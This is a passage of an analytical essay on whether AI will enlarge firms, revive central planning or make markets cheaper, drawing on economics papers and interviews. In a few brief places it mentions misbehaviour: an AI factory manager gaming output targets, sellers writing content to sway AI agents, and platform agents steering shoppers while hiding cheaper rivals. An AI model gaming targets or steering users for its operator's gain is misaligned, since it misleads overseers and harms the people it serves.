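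Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. This goes a step beyond the model, because centrally owned companies would still have to outcompete the others or buy them. The abstract became slightly more cautious between the September 2025 draft, where powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control, and the published chapter, where it "can shift" it.

### A company run by copies

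The café model still has human managers. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company without them, where AI does every job and can do almost anything a person can.

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the company had chips for. These copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and handle every negotiation. Patel argues that they would also share one aim, so staff putting their own interests first would no longer be a problem.

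The copies could also pass what they learned back to a central AI, through written summaries or direct changes to its weights. Human chief executives mostly see filtered reports, but the central AI could learn from every customer conversation. Patel suggests Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for it. Before Google bought a rival, for instance, the AI could simulate how regulators and competitors would react over several years. A good decision could be worth billions to a giant company but much less to a small one, so the giant could afford to spend far more on getting it right.

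Copying and merging would weaken one of the oldest explanations for limits on firm size. *The Headless Firm* (2026) applies a model that Williamson published in 1967, in which each layer of management loses some of the control exerted from the top. Suppose a company has 15,625 front-line workers and every boss supervises five people, so instructions pass through six steps. If each step preserves 90% of what the top intended, only 53% reaches the front line. If AI lets each boss supervise 25 people, instructions pass through only three steps and 73% gets through. If the share preserved at each step also rises to 99%, 97% gets through, and a much taller hierarchy becomes practical.

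*The Headless Firm* also describes a cost of updating old systems as knowledge changes, which rises faster than firm size because large companies have more systems that depend on each other. AI would then favour large hierarchies mainly in fields where knowledge goes out of date slowly.

Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. The essay predicts much larger firms but not necessarily a single one, because a company would still need profits and losses to judge its plans. The ability to copy AI engineers doesn't obviously favour large companies, since a small company might be able to rent the same ones. Patel argues that data and intellectual property would become the main advantage. General Motors could obtain engineers as good as Tesla's, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's driving records. Conflicts of interest would also remain between shareholders,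 who would know almost nothing about the company, and an AI chief executive with nearly complete knowledge of it.

### Skilled workers and good colleagues

Patel takes it for granted that AI copies would work together almost perfectly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, treat this as an ability that AI may or may not have. Writing at Google DeepMind, they distinguish competence, which is how well a worker does a task, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their illustrative economy, each worker in a firm of *m* workers produces

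*L* × *e*^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

*L* is the firm's competence. The next term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. In the last term, *y* is the workers' average coordination ability. As long as *y* is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, because people deal with more colleagues. Output per worker peaks when the firm has φ/(1 − *y*) − 1 workers. Doubling competence doubles output, but it doesn't change the best firm size, because *L* doesn't appear in that formula.

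Coordination has a very different effect. The table uses the authors' value of 1.75 for φ.

| Coordination ability (*y*) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Above 1, each extra copy raises the output of all the others by enough to outweigh the friction. If the market is large enough to absorb the output, one giant AI firm supplies it. Smaller markets can still support firms with human workers, because a giant firm couldn't sell its extra output there. The paper calls the formula somewhat ad hoc, so the numbers of workers shouldn't be taken literally. But the model shows that AI could become superhuman at every task without making firms any larger.

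Current AI probably falls short of the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. AI has improved a great deal since, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Most came from single agents that could work on a problem for longer.

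### Falling costs and new industries

Companies could also grow because AI makes each extra unit cheaper to produce. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes "automation feedback loops", in which AI agents generate data as they work, the company trains them on it, and every copy improves at once. Suppose one insurer handles ten million claims a year and another handles 100,000. The larger insurer's agents learn from a hundred times as many cases, so it may be able to process claims more cheaply, cut its prices and attract more customers, whose claims give it even more data.

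Whether a feedback loop like this raises sales concentration depends on who keeps the data. If both insurers rent agents from the same developer, and the developer trains on all their claims, the smaller insurer gets the improvement too.

AI may also draw companies into new industries. What an agent learns in one field may help it in another, and cheaper coordination would let one company maintain many capabilities. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities, or split to separate them. In the model, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large firms that each operate in many industries, as varied capabilities become cheaper to maintain and the same capabilities become valuable in different markets. If the real economy behaved like this, we could infer little about the future from slow changes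 in firm size.

Large size would not automatically bring market power. A company might operate in 30 industries and face several strong rivals in each of them.

### What earlier computers did to decision-making

Computers have already moved some decisions to head office. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. It based these instructions on forecasts of customer traffic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying that the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

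Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. In 1991 it launched Retail Link, a system that automatically generated restocking orders for each store. Managers at headquarters, rather than in the stores, decided which items each store would carry and how many of each.

Both companies sold standard products at many similar sites, which is where central direction should work best. Walmart's Retail Link system also gave suppliers live sales data. Walmart therefore centralised its own decisions while working more closely with manufacturers it didn't own.

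Other computer systems have moved decisions down to lower-level workers. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of nurses, who with easier access to information can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor. Easier communication, by contrast, has reduced the authority of ambassadors. A century ago, an ambassador far from home might have had to decide on war or peace, but today he can ask his government.

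A plant manager can learn to make a decision herself or ask headquarters each time it comes up. Suppose that keeping up the knowledge for one kind of decision costs $10 a month, and asking costs $3 each time. She should learn to handle any decision that comes up at least four times a month. If the cost of asking falls to $1, she should ask about everything that comes up fewer than ten times a month. If asking still costs $3 but the cost of learning falls to $3 a month, she should handle anything that comes up more than once a month. If both costs fall by half, she should still handle the same decisions herself as before.

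To test this, Bloom and colleagues combined their own survey of American and European manufacturing plants with data on the software the plants used. They asked how much freedom plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and sales. Plant managers had more freedom in companies that used enterprise resource planning, which brings data on orders, stocks, staff and finance into one system. In plants that used computer-aided design and manufacturing, production workers had more freedom and their managers supervised more people. In companies with an intranet, both workers and plant managers had less freedom.

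Companies that already trusted their plant managers may have bought different software. To check, the researchers used each plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading vendor of resource planning software began, because companies nearer to it were more likely to adopt the software. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications costs between countries. Both checks supported their explanation, though plants near Walldorf may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as management traditions.

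AI makes it easier both to get information and to communicate it. A nurse with a diagnostic AI needs to ask a doctor less often, but a hospital could also use AI to read every nurse's notes and send back instructions. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on local authority will depend on which of these uses companies adopt. Their study measured who makes decisions within companies, so it doesn't show whether companies will grow.

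### Experts and their AI teams

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) applies the same theory of knowing and asking to AI. In its model, workers try to solve problems and take the ones they can't solve to an expert. If each worker can solve a share *z* of the problems, and each request takes a share *h* of the expert's time, one expert can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers. AI agents can do either job. They all have the same knowledge, and every firm can rent them at the same price.

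In one of the paper's examples, *h* is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. Before AI, the best expert supports about 8.5 workers. If an AI can solve 42.5% of problems, she switches to a team of about 3.5 AI agents, which ask for help more often than her old staff but cost less. If the AI can solve 85% of problems, she can support about 13 agents. Better AI could therefore first shrink her team and later make it larger than before.

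The effect also differs between experts. The weaker AI gives the least knowledgeable experts larger teams, because it requires less help than their old staff did. With the stronger AI, everyone who remains an expert has a larger team. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a related model in which teams also shrink and then grow as AI automates more of the workers' tasks. In some cases the hierarchy disappears, because the workers no longer need to ask anyone for help.

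Larger teams do not necessarily mean giant firms. In the main model of Ide and Talamàs, a firm has at most two layers, with one expert at the top, so it can have only as many workers as that expert can support. Headquarters also has no special access to AI. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is more computing power than people can supervise, so some of the AI works in single-agent firms.

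## Does AI overcome the objections to central planning?

A café chain run by AI would still buy its coffee on a market and could lose customers to rivals, but a planner for a whole economy would have no outside prices and no rivals. Some people think AI could make central planning work anyway. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted on a University at Buffalo blog, calls AI "a real alternative to the market signals" that people have used to justify free markets. The AI company Thinking Machines took the opposite view in July 2026, citing Hayek to argue that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, not because of a lack of intelligence. DBx (2026), who posted the statement on the blog Cafe Hayek, added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could.

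Besides calculating, a planner has to learn what people already know, discover what nobody knows yet, and get honest reports.

### Learning what local people know

In most organisations, the person who notices something also has to make sense of it. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, argued that AI could separate these jobs, with cheap sensors collecting information everywhere and a central system interpreting it. A chief executive's brain isn't much bigger than an employee's, but a central AI model could be thousands of times larger than the models doing the daily work. Tesla already does something similar: its cars record millions of miles of driving, headquarters trains its software on the recordings, and every car gets the update.

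Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay against planning, accepts that self-driving cars now have this skill, which their software learned from examples.

The essay treats driving as an easy case, though, and contrasts it with a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but couldn't list all the cues. An AI model could learn only from what somebody chose to record, which might include the transcript and whether he repaid the loan, but not the handshake. The manager can also change the conversation by asking a different question, and her own reputation is at stake.

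These are real advantages, but a bank only needs an AI that predicts repayment at least as well as she does, even if it doesn't experience the meeting the same way. The bank could test this by comparing default rates. An AI could also hold the meeting itself and ask its own questions.

In *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, Karadimas (2023) argues more generally that people on the spot observe local events directly, whereas AI receives only representations of them, such as records and measurements, which always leave something out. But a representation can be incomplete and still be good enough to act on, as the price of tin was for the tin users in Hayek's example.

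Facts that nobody has a reason to record are harder for a planner to obtain. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. A planner might know her bank balance and her commute, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. An AI assistant could learn this by talking to her, if she were willing to tell it. AI has therefore weakened the objection from tacit knowledge a good deal, but part of the remaining objection is that people may not be willing to share what they know.

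### Where the data come from

Even if a planner could collect every fact that a market economy records today, Boettke and Candela (2023) would still object. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, they argue that computing cannot replace the competition that produces those facts. The economist Lynne Kiesling makes a similar distinction in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. She argues that computers process data, but economic calculation means judging what is worth giving up for what, which people do when they face an actual choice.

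Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, quotes Kiesling's example of a can of sparkling water. Most people don't know what they would pay for one until they face a choice, such as at an airport where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or after walking five miles on a hot day.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, applies the argument to today's AI models, which learn from data that market economies produced. A model's training data may include last year's steel price, but that price came from buyers with different uses for the steel bidding against each other. If the bidding stopped, the data would gradually go out of date.

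The best reply, from Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), is that planners could publish shadow prices, which local managers could use much as they use market prices today. A manager who saw the shadow price of copper rise could switch to aluminium without explaining to anyone how she did it. Planners would also start with many technically possible production methods and use the calculation to choose the economical ones, something Boettke and Candela had said planners could not do. Paul Cockshott has projected that a supercomputer could draw up a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, so planners could revise it every day.

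Consumers would still choose what to buy and pay in tokens. As in Cottrell and Cockshott's labour-time scheme, the planner would make more of any product that sold for more than it cost, but it would measure cost in shadow prices instead of labour.

Suppose a jar of apple jam sells for 6 tokens and costs 4 to make, so the planner orders more. Apples then become scarcer and their shadow price rises, which raises the cost of each jar, while the extra jam sells for less. The planner stops expanding production when price and cost meet at 5.

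This keeps the planner's data on consumer goods current, so Kiesling's sparkling water example is not a problem for this scheme. The scheme is weaker for machines and materials, because shadow prices are only as accurate as the planner's figures on what each factory can do. In a market, someone who sees a better use for a machine can outbid its current owner, but a manager under the plan who thinks a shadow price is wrong has no money to bid with. The planner could give managers budgets and let them bid, but that would bring back much of the market the plan was meant to replace. Dapprich and Greenwood also concede that their model plans whole sectors rather than individual sites, and that researchers have so far calculated plans only for small test economies.

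One simulation appears to favour planning. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates economies with 150 sectors and scores each system on problems such as unmet needs, inequality and corruption, so lower scores are better. The planner averaged 0.10 in the main runs, compared with 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for a more sophisticated one.

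But the author warns that the design favours the planner. Only the planner used a table of which sectors supply which, and the simulation fixed the planner's score for rights violations at zero. In a typical run, 41% of sectors had no firm at all, whereas in a real market an empty industry would be very attractive to new firms. The simulation is a useful template for a fairer test, but it isn't evidence that planning would outperform the market in such a test.

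*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) turns Mises's argument against central planning into formal logic, but it covers only "flesh-and-blood" planners, so it doesn't settle whether AI overcomes the argument either.

### Products nobody has asked for

In 1979 Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, and it was a huge success. The Cosmos Institute uses this case to argue that some preferences don't exist until the product does. The planner in Dapprich and Greenwood's scheme would also struggle to gauge demand for a new product, since a product that isn't in the shops has no token price.

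Martinelli turns this into a claim that central planning is impossible in principle. He distinguishes three levels of agency. An active agent, such as a thermostat, responds to its surroundings. A reactive agent can work out how to reach a goal that someone gives it. A proactive agent can come up with new goals. Martinelli argues that entrepreneurs are proactive, and that neither AI, however advanced, nor a public body can replace them.

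This conclusion depends heavily on what AI will never be able to do. Davidson similarly described AI as entirely backward-looking and cited a 2023 experiment in which language models failed to generalise beyond their training data. AI systems have since solved research problems that no human had solved, so that experiment is now weak evidence. Inventing a popular product differs from solving a research problem because nobody can check in advance whether people will like it. But Morita couldn't check either, and an AI planner could make a small batch of each of a thousand different gadgets and see which ones people chose.

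Another objection, from the economist Robert Murphy, is that a planner would have to consider infinitely many possible future products. Dapprich and Greenwood cite the reply that entrepreneurs in a market don't do this either, because there are a finite number of them with a finite number of ideas.

The Walkman is also an awkward example for critics of central authority, because the head of a large company overruled its staff and disregarded its surveys. The market mattered because Sony could try the product without anyone else's permission, and customers could refuse to buy it.

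A single planner would find it harder to reproduce the disagreement among investors. Boettke and colleagues argue that recognising an opportunity is a tacit skill, so an economy with fewer decision-makers will recognise fewer opportunities. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 10% chance of convincing any one investor. An inventor who can approach 20 investors with independent opinions has an 88% chance of convincing at least one. If AI made a single planner five times as likely as one investor to see the idea's merit, the planner would still reject it half the time, and the inventor would have no one else to ask.

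The 20 investors would also fund more bad ideas, and their advantage depends on their thinking differently from one another. If they all asked the same AI model for advice, they might be little better than one investor. A planner could try to create disagreement by giving many different AI systems their own budgets. The discovery objection would then be much weaker, as long as the planner didn't take the budgets back whenever it disagreed with the systems' decisions.

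### Honest machines and human customers

Ege Erdil, the other co-founder of Mechanize in Patel's interview, thought AI might also weaken the objection from incentives. Markets exist partly to give people a reason to work well. Employers can only select workers whose preferences suit the job, but developers can train an AI system to have the preferences they want. Davidson goes further and writes that machines are "simply not opportunistic".

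That is too optimistic, because developers still can't reliably give AI systems exactly the aims they intend. An AI factory manager that learned to maximise its recorded output could cause much the same trouble as a Soviet one. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists such gaming of targets among the problems AI planning would still face.

Even with perfectly honest AI workers, a planner would need information from people. Cockshott and Cottrell, who support planning, accept this. Boettke and Candela's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes them as writing that planners need incentives that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information".

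Suppose a planner hands out flour according to what bakers order. Bakers who need 100 sacks learn to order 130. The planner's AI detects this and delivers only 100 sacks for every 130 ordered. An honest baker who orders 100 now gets 77, so she has to exaggerate too. If the others then order 170 to stay ahead, the AI's old data no longer describe how bakers behave. The Cosmos Institute argues more generally that people change their behaviour when someone observes and acts on it, so the planner never has a fixed economy to measure.

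Companies have the same problem with customers who learn how to get discounts. A planner could also check what people report, for example by counting sacks with cameras, and AI would make this much cheaper. Fernández Salguero's simulation had audits with penalties, and lying brought no benefit. But it included only one pattern of exaggeration, and real people would look for others.

The incentive objection would be weakest in an economy where AI did all the work, since the planner would then only need people to report what they wanted. Today people still do most of the work, and Dapprich and Greenwood leave open what would motivate workers to innovate and to use shadow prices well.

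### Could Apple have planned Uruk?

Each of these objections looks weaker if only AI improves, but AI would also change the economy that the planner has to manage. Patel illustrated this with Uruk, a city in ancient Mesopotamia. He thought that Apple, with all its computers, could plan Uruk's economy and might even improve it, but could not plan today's world economy. Besiroglu made the same point about the future, arguing that a planner could process more information but would also have more to process, because the economy would be larger and more complex.

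The outcome depends on whether the planner's capacity grows faster than the economy's complexity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner can handle 1% of an economy's complexity today and its capacity doubles every year.

| Complexity of the economy | When the planner catches up |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | After about 7 years |
| Doubles every two years | After about 13 years |
| Doubles every year | Never |

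The last row is worth taking seriously because the AI that helps the planner would also help everyone else to design products, change suppliers and outwit the planner. Boettke and colleagues argue that companies may soon have computing power similar to the planner's, and that together they will always use more knowledge than the planner does. "Always" is too strong, because a planner with access to every company's records could see connections that no single company sees.

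A planner who controls production could also slow the growth of complexity, for example by offering three models of car instead of 300. This would make the economy easier to plan, though many people would like it less. A planner also doesn't have to master all the complexity to compete with markets, which handle it imperfectly too.

The Uruk argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that better AI will eventually make planning work. It doesn't prove that planning is impossible, because AI's ability to plan could still grow faster than the economy's complexity. Erdil guessed that central planning would probably not be optimal, and he doubted that anyone had thought the question through in much detail.

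The example may also make planning look easier than it is. Apple would bring 5,000 years of later science to Uruk, which would help the city even if Apple didn't plan its economy. To plan it, Apple would still need to know how much barley each farmer had, and the farmers might hide some.

### A planner that knows enough

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks central planning would still be dangerous even if AI solved the information problem. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, he cited the famine that killed millions of Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information to calculate the right allocations, and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible; a planner with better data could have taken even more.

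Acemoglu also doubts that AI could solve the information problem, because Hayek was concerned with how an economy creates information as it adapts to change. Dapprich and Greenwood's scheme is the strongest reply to this point, because frequent replanning, consumer choice and published shadow prices could let a planned economy keep producing new information and adapting to it.

They have no comparable reply to the objection about power, because they leave political processes aside. Whoever controlled the software could override consumers' choices, although consumers would arguably hold some power because their purchases would change the plan without any official's approval. Acemoglu's example shows that central control can be disastrous even when the planner has the information it needs. This is a reason not to want such a planner, but it doesn't settle whether one could run an economy efficiently.

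Acemoglu applied a milder version of his worry to companies. He pointed out that Google and Microsoft, which he saw as leading AI development, are in the business of centralising information.

### Planning a very large firm

Zou expects AI to strengthen planning inside firms and platforms, and thinks such planning works best within a competitive market. Davidson agrees with Mises that companies need outside markets to plan, and cites an example from the historian Richard Langlois. In the 1920s General Motors set up elaborate systems for sending local information to headquarters, but it discovered during a downturn in 1924 that it had no reliable data on the sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had to arrange reports from dealers and pay an outside firm for figures on new car registrations.

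AI could probably have prevented that particular failure, since a modern carmaker can track every sale. It would not have told General Motors what steel was worth to other companies. The objections to planning therefore apply differently to a very large firm:

| Objection | Planner for a whole economy | Very large firm that sees outside prices |
|---|---|---|
| No real prices for machines and materials | Remains, though shadow prices help | Mostly disappears, except for parts that only the firm makes and uses |
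| Local and tacit knowledge | Weaker wherever AI can learn from recorded behaviour | Equally weakened |
| Discovery | Remains if one body decides what to try | Weaker, because outsiders also make discoveries |
| Dishonest reports | Weaker for AI workers, but remains for people | The same inside the firm, though it can compare its costs with outside prices |
| Growing complexity | Undecided | Weaker, because the firm can buy what it can't plan |

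The objections about discovery and complexity weaken most when the planner is a giant firm in a market rather than a state. If a giant electronics company rejects the next Walkman, a smaller one can make it, and the giant can then copy the product or buy the company. A giant can also leave the hardest work to suppliers and plan only what it understands. If it plans badly, it can go bankrupt while the rest of the economy carries on.

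These advantages fade as the firm absorbs the companies around it, though the loss of outside prices that Rothbard warned about would be gradual. The last market price of a valve, for example, would be a good guide at first, but a worse one each year as materials and methods changed.

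## Could AI agents make markets cheaper and firms smaller?

Even a very large firm would buy goods and services whose production it couldn't plan, and AI agents could make buying much cheaper. Companies would then have less reason to do work themselves. Small companies could also buy legal, purchasing and accounting expertise that only large companies can afford to employ today.

### How agents cut the cost of a deal

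Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, expect agents to change every stage of a transaction, starting with the search for a supplier. Suppose suppliers' prices for an order range evenly from $1,000 to $1,200, and each quote takes $20 of an employee's time. The lowest of *n* quotes will average 1,000 + 200/(*n* + 1) dollars. A second quote lowers the price by $33 on average, but a third lowers it by less than $17, so the buyer should stop at two. She then spends an average of about $1,107, including $40 on quotes. If an agent can get a quote for 10 cents, it should get 44, and the total falls to about $1,009. Nearly two-thirds of the saving comes from a lower price, and the rest from spending less on quotes.

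Sellers may not let prices converge so easily. The internet mostly didn't remove price differences between sellers, though many economists expected it to. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and become less willing to switch.

Agents may also bargain differently from people, who often settle because they have other things to do. An agent's main limit is computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

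Once the parties agree on a price, an agent could draft terms for events too unlikely to justify a lawyer's time, and then check every delivery against them. In Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine, an agent might have included a term about ash. The contract would still have gaps, since the agent can't write terms for problems that no one, itself included, has thought of.

A buyer also has to know who she is dealing with, which gets harder when one fraudster can run thousands of convincing agents. Shahidi and colleagues discuss verified credentials, reputation records, and digital identities that link an agent to a real person. These would probably help small suppliers most, because buyers already tend to trust well-known companies.

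They expect agents to spread first in markets where people already pay a human go-between, such as property and recruitment. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their work, Rothschild agrees about the early stages but thinks the larger gains may come later from tiny, frequent transactions. For example, an agent could buy a single piece of data for less than a cent, a purchase that would never be worth a person's time.

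### Matching people with work

Cheap agents could also make better-designed markets practical. Shahidi and colleagues' example is deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. American hospitals use a version of it to assign new doctors. For freelancers and clients, it would work like this:

1. Every freelancer applies to her favourite client.
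2. Each client provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected freelancer applies to her next choice. Clients compare new applicants with the one they are holding, and may switch.
4. When nobody has another application to make, the provisional matches become final.

Suppose two freelancers, Ana and Ben, apply to a bakery, and a third, Cleo, applies to a clinic. The bakery prefers Ben, so Ana tries the clinic, which prefers her to Cleo. Cleo then applies to her second choice, a school, and the process ends. Ana would still rather work for the bakery, but it prefers Ben. Economists call this match stable because no freelancer and client would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Freelancers can't get a better result by lying about their preferences, though clients sometimes can.

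The procedure needs a lot of information. With 1,000 freelancers and 1,000 clients, a full set of rankings has two million entries. Most online job markets make simple recommendations instead, and often show everyone the same "best" options. An agent could build a ranking from its user's past choices and a paragraph about what she wants.

The match would only be as good as these rankings, and small errors add up when people care about many things at once. An agent might therefore be better at selling a house, where price and speed matter most, than at choosing one to live in.

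If such matching worked well, a company could assemble a team for each project instead of keeping one on staff. But everyone would then depend on whoever ran the matching system. That operator could change the rules to favour some companies, even though it wouldn't own them or direct their work.

### The pump company with AI

The pump company from the make-or-buy example made its own motors for 110 each, including 6 for internal coordination. Buying them cost 112, including 12 in transaction costs. The table shows how AI could change the decision, again with invented numbers.

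| What changes | Cost of buying | Cost of making | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 | 110 | Make |
| Transaction and internal coordination costs both fall by 75% | 103 | 105.5 | Buy |
| Transaction costs fall by 25%, internal coordination costs by 90% | 109 | 104.6 | Make |
| Both fall by 75%, and AI also cuts the company's production cost from 104 to 101 | 103 | 102.5 | Make |
| Both fall by 75%, but the risk of hold-up adds 3 to the cost of buying | 106 | 105.5 | Make |

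When both coordination costs fall by 75%, the company saves 9 per motor if it buys them and only 4.5 if it makes them, so it switches to the specialist. Any equal percentage fall of more than a third is enough to cause the switch, because the extra cost of coordinating through the market, which started at 6, then drops below the specialist's production advantage of 4. As both kinds of coordination become nearly free, the work goes to whoever can produce most cheaply.

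AI might instead cut internal costs much further, because agents inside one company can share data more freely than agents from different companies. In the third row, this keeps production in-house. But even if internal coordination were free, the company would still buy from outside if transaction costs fell by more than two-thirds.

The last two rows show why coordination costs alone don't determine whether a firm makes or buys its parts. AI may help the pump company make small batches almost as cheaply as the specialist makes large ones. Or the pumps may need an unusual motor that only one supplier can make. The pump company might then want the residual control rights that come with owning the motor factory.

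Buying motors can also make some firms larger. The specialist is cheaper because it makes more motors, so if many pump companies switched from making their own to buying from it, they would shrink and the specialist would grow. Vertical integration would fall, but sales concentration in motors could rise.

### Specialists behind a shared standard

*The Headless Firm*, whose authors founded a company in this field, predicts that the specialists will be small. In its "headless" arrangement, customers tell one AI system what they want, and the system passes each task to a specialised agent from an outside supplier.

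Connecting many suppliers used to be expensive. If 100 pieces of software each need a separate connection to every other piece, there are 4,950 connections to maintain. A standard shared by all of them reduces that to 100. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, is one such standard for connecting AI models to tools and data.

Somebody also has to check the results. In the paper's model, checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs

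*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*².

The first term is the cost of testing each supplier's part. If γ is below 1, suppliers can share many of the tests, so this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of checking that the parts agree with each other, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose work has to agree. The constants *b* and *d* set how expensive each kind of checking is.

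Suppose *b* and *d* are 1 and γ is one half. If all the parts are independent, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4. If *q* is 0.1, the same increase in suppliers raises it from 3.6 to 29.6. Many small suppliers could therefore divide up research or drafting, but would struggle with a bank's core ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others.

Specialists have the largest advantage where knowledge changes quickly. If keeping a tax system up to date costs $500,000 a year, a company that does it alone pays the full amount, while a specialist with 200 clients spends $2,500 per client. *The Headless Firm* therefore predicts that large firms will break up in fields like law, medicine and software, and grow in logistics and manufacturing.

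The paper predicts that even in the fast-moving fields, a few massive companies will run the systems that pass work to the small specialists. It doesn't test these predictions against data on firm sizes, and it assumes that γ is below 1.

One of its examples of a tiny, productive company is WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it for $19 billion in 2014. So a company with very few staff can still end up inside a giant one.

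### Who answers for bought-in work?

A company can buy work from an AI supplier and still be responsible for it. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies this to firms that sell specialised AI for fields like accounting and law. Founders and investors have urged these firms to let general-purpose agents deal with the customer and supply only the expertise those agents use. Hydari and Muzaffar think this is right for some kinds of work and destructive for others.

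Hydari and Muzaffar's *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) bases the choice on how much it costs to check the work and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. Extracting figures from invoices is cheap to check, so an agent can buy it from almost anyone. An audit opinion needs evidence, review and the signature of a professional who can defend it later. Many firms will do both kinds of work. A legal AI firm might sell citation checking to any agent but keep control of the process that produces a finished court brief.

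Outsourcing to agents can also create new internal work, which Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. If employees have written a $500 spending limit into the instructions of 40 agents, somebody has to find, correct and retest all 40 when the limit changes. If nobody kept a list, some agents will go on approving purchases under the old rule. Make-or-buy calculations that leave out this work will underestimate the cost of buying.

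The need for accountability keeps some tasks inside one firm, but that firm doesn't have to be giant. A small accounting practice can sign an audit. *The Headless Firm* predicts that some mid-sized firms will survive as "trust boutiques", which would charge for taking responsibility for agents' work and employ far fewer people. A large company may still have an advantage where mistakes are very expensive, because it can more easily pay for them.

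These limits can also change. Robo-advisers now manage investments by algorithm under the same legal duties as other registered advisers, and lawyers use software to review documents in bulk.

### How cheap transactions can go wrong

Easier transactions aren't always better, partly because sellers will try to manipulate agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to hurt firms that profit from their customers' mistakes, since advertising slogans and confusing phone tariffs shouldn't sway a rational agent. But those firms can adapt. Some people already write web content to influence language models, and sellers may also make their prices harder to compare.

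Agents can also fail when nobody is trying to trick them. *The Headless Firm* cites tests in which agents' success at tasks varied by more than 50% depending on the design and content of the apps they used. A small seller with an unusual website could therefore lose orders to a worse competitor whose site is easier for agents to use. If millions of shoppers relied on the same model, they would all pass over the same sellers, and easier search could concentrate sales instead of spreading them among small firms.

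Easier transactions can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm's help with written job applications significantly raised hiring rates, so each applicant has good reason to use such help. But suppose 100 people want 20 jobs and each sends five applications. Each employer then has an average of 25 to read. If everyone's agent applies for every job, each employer has 100 to read, and there are still only 20 jobs. A tailored letter would also no longer show that the applicant really wants that job.

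Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may therefore have to charge for actions that used to be free, such as posting on social media. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI systems for each visit. These charges deliberately bring back some transaction costs so that people use the market only when they are serious.

### Whose agent is it?

The effect on small firms also depends on who controls the agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shopper's own agent can compare Amazon with Walmart and carry her preferences between them. A platform's agent has better access to that platform's data and needs little setup, but it may steer her towards whatever earns the platform most and never mention a cheaper rival.

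Rothschild argues that large platforms owe part of their power to how hard it is for customers and sellers to communicate elsewhere. Agents that could talk freely to any business would remove much of that difficulty. But a platform can prevent this by restricting which agents may talk to each other within its system, so leaving would still be hard.

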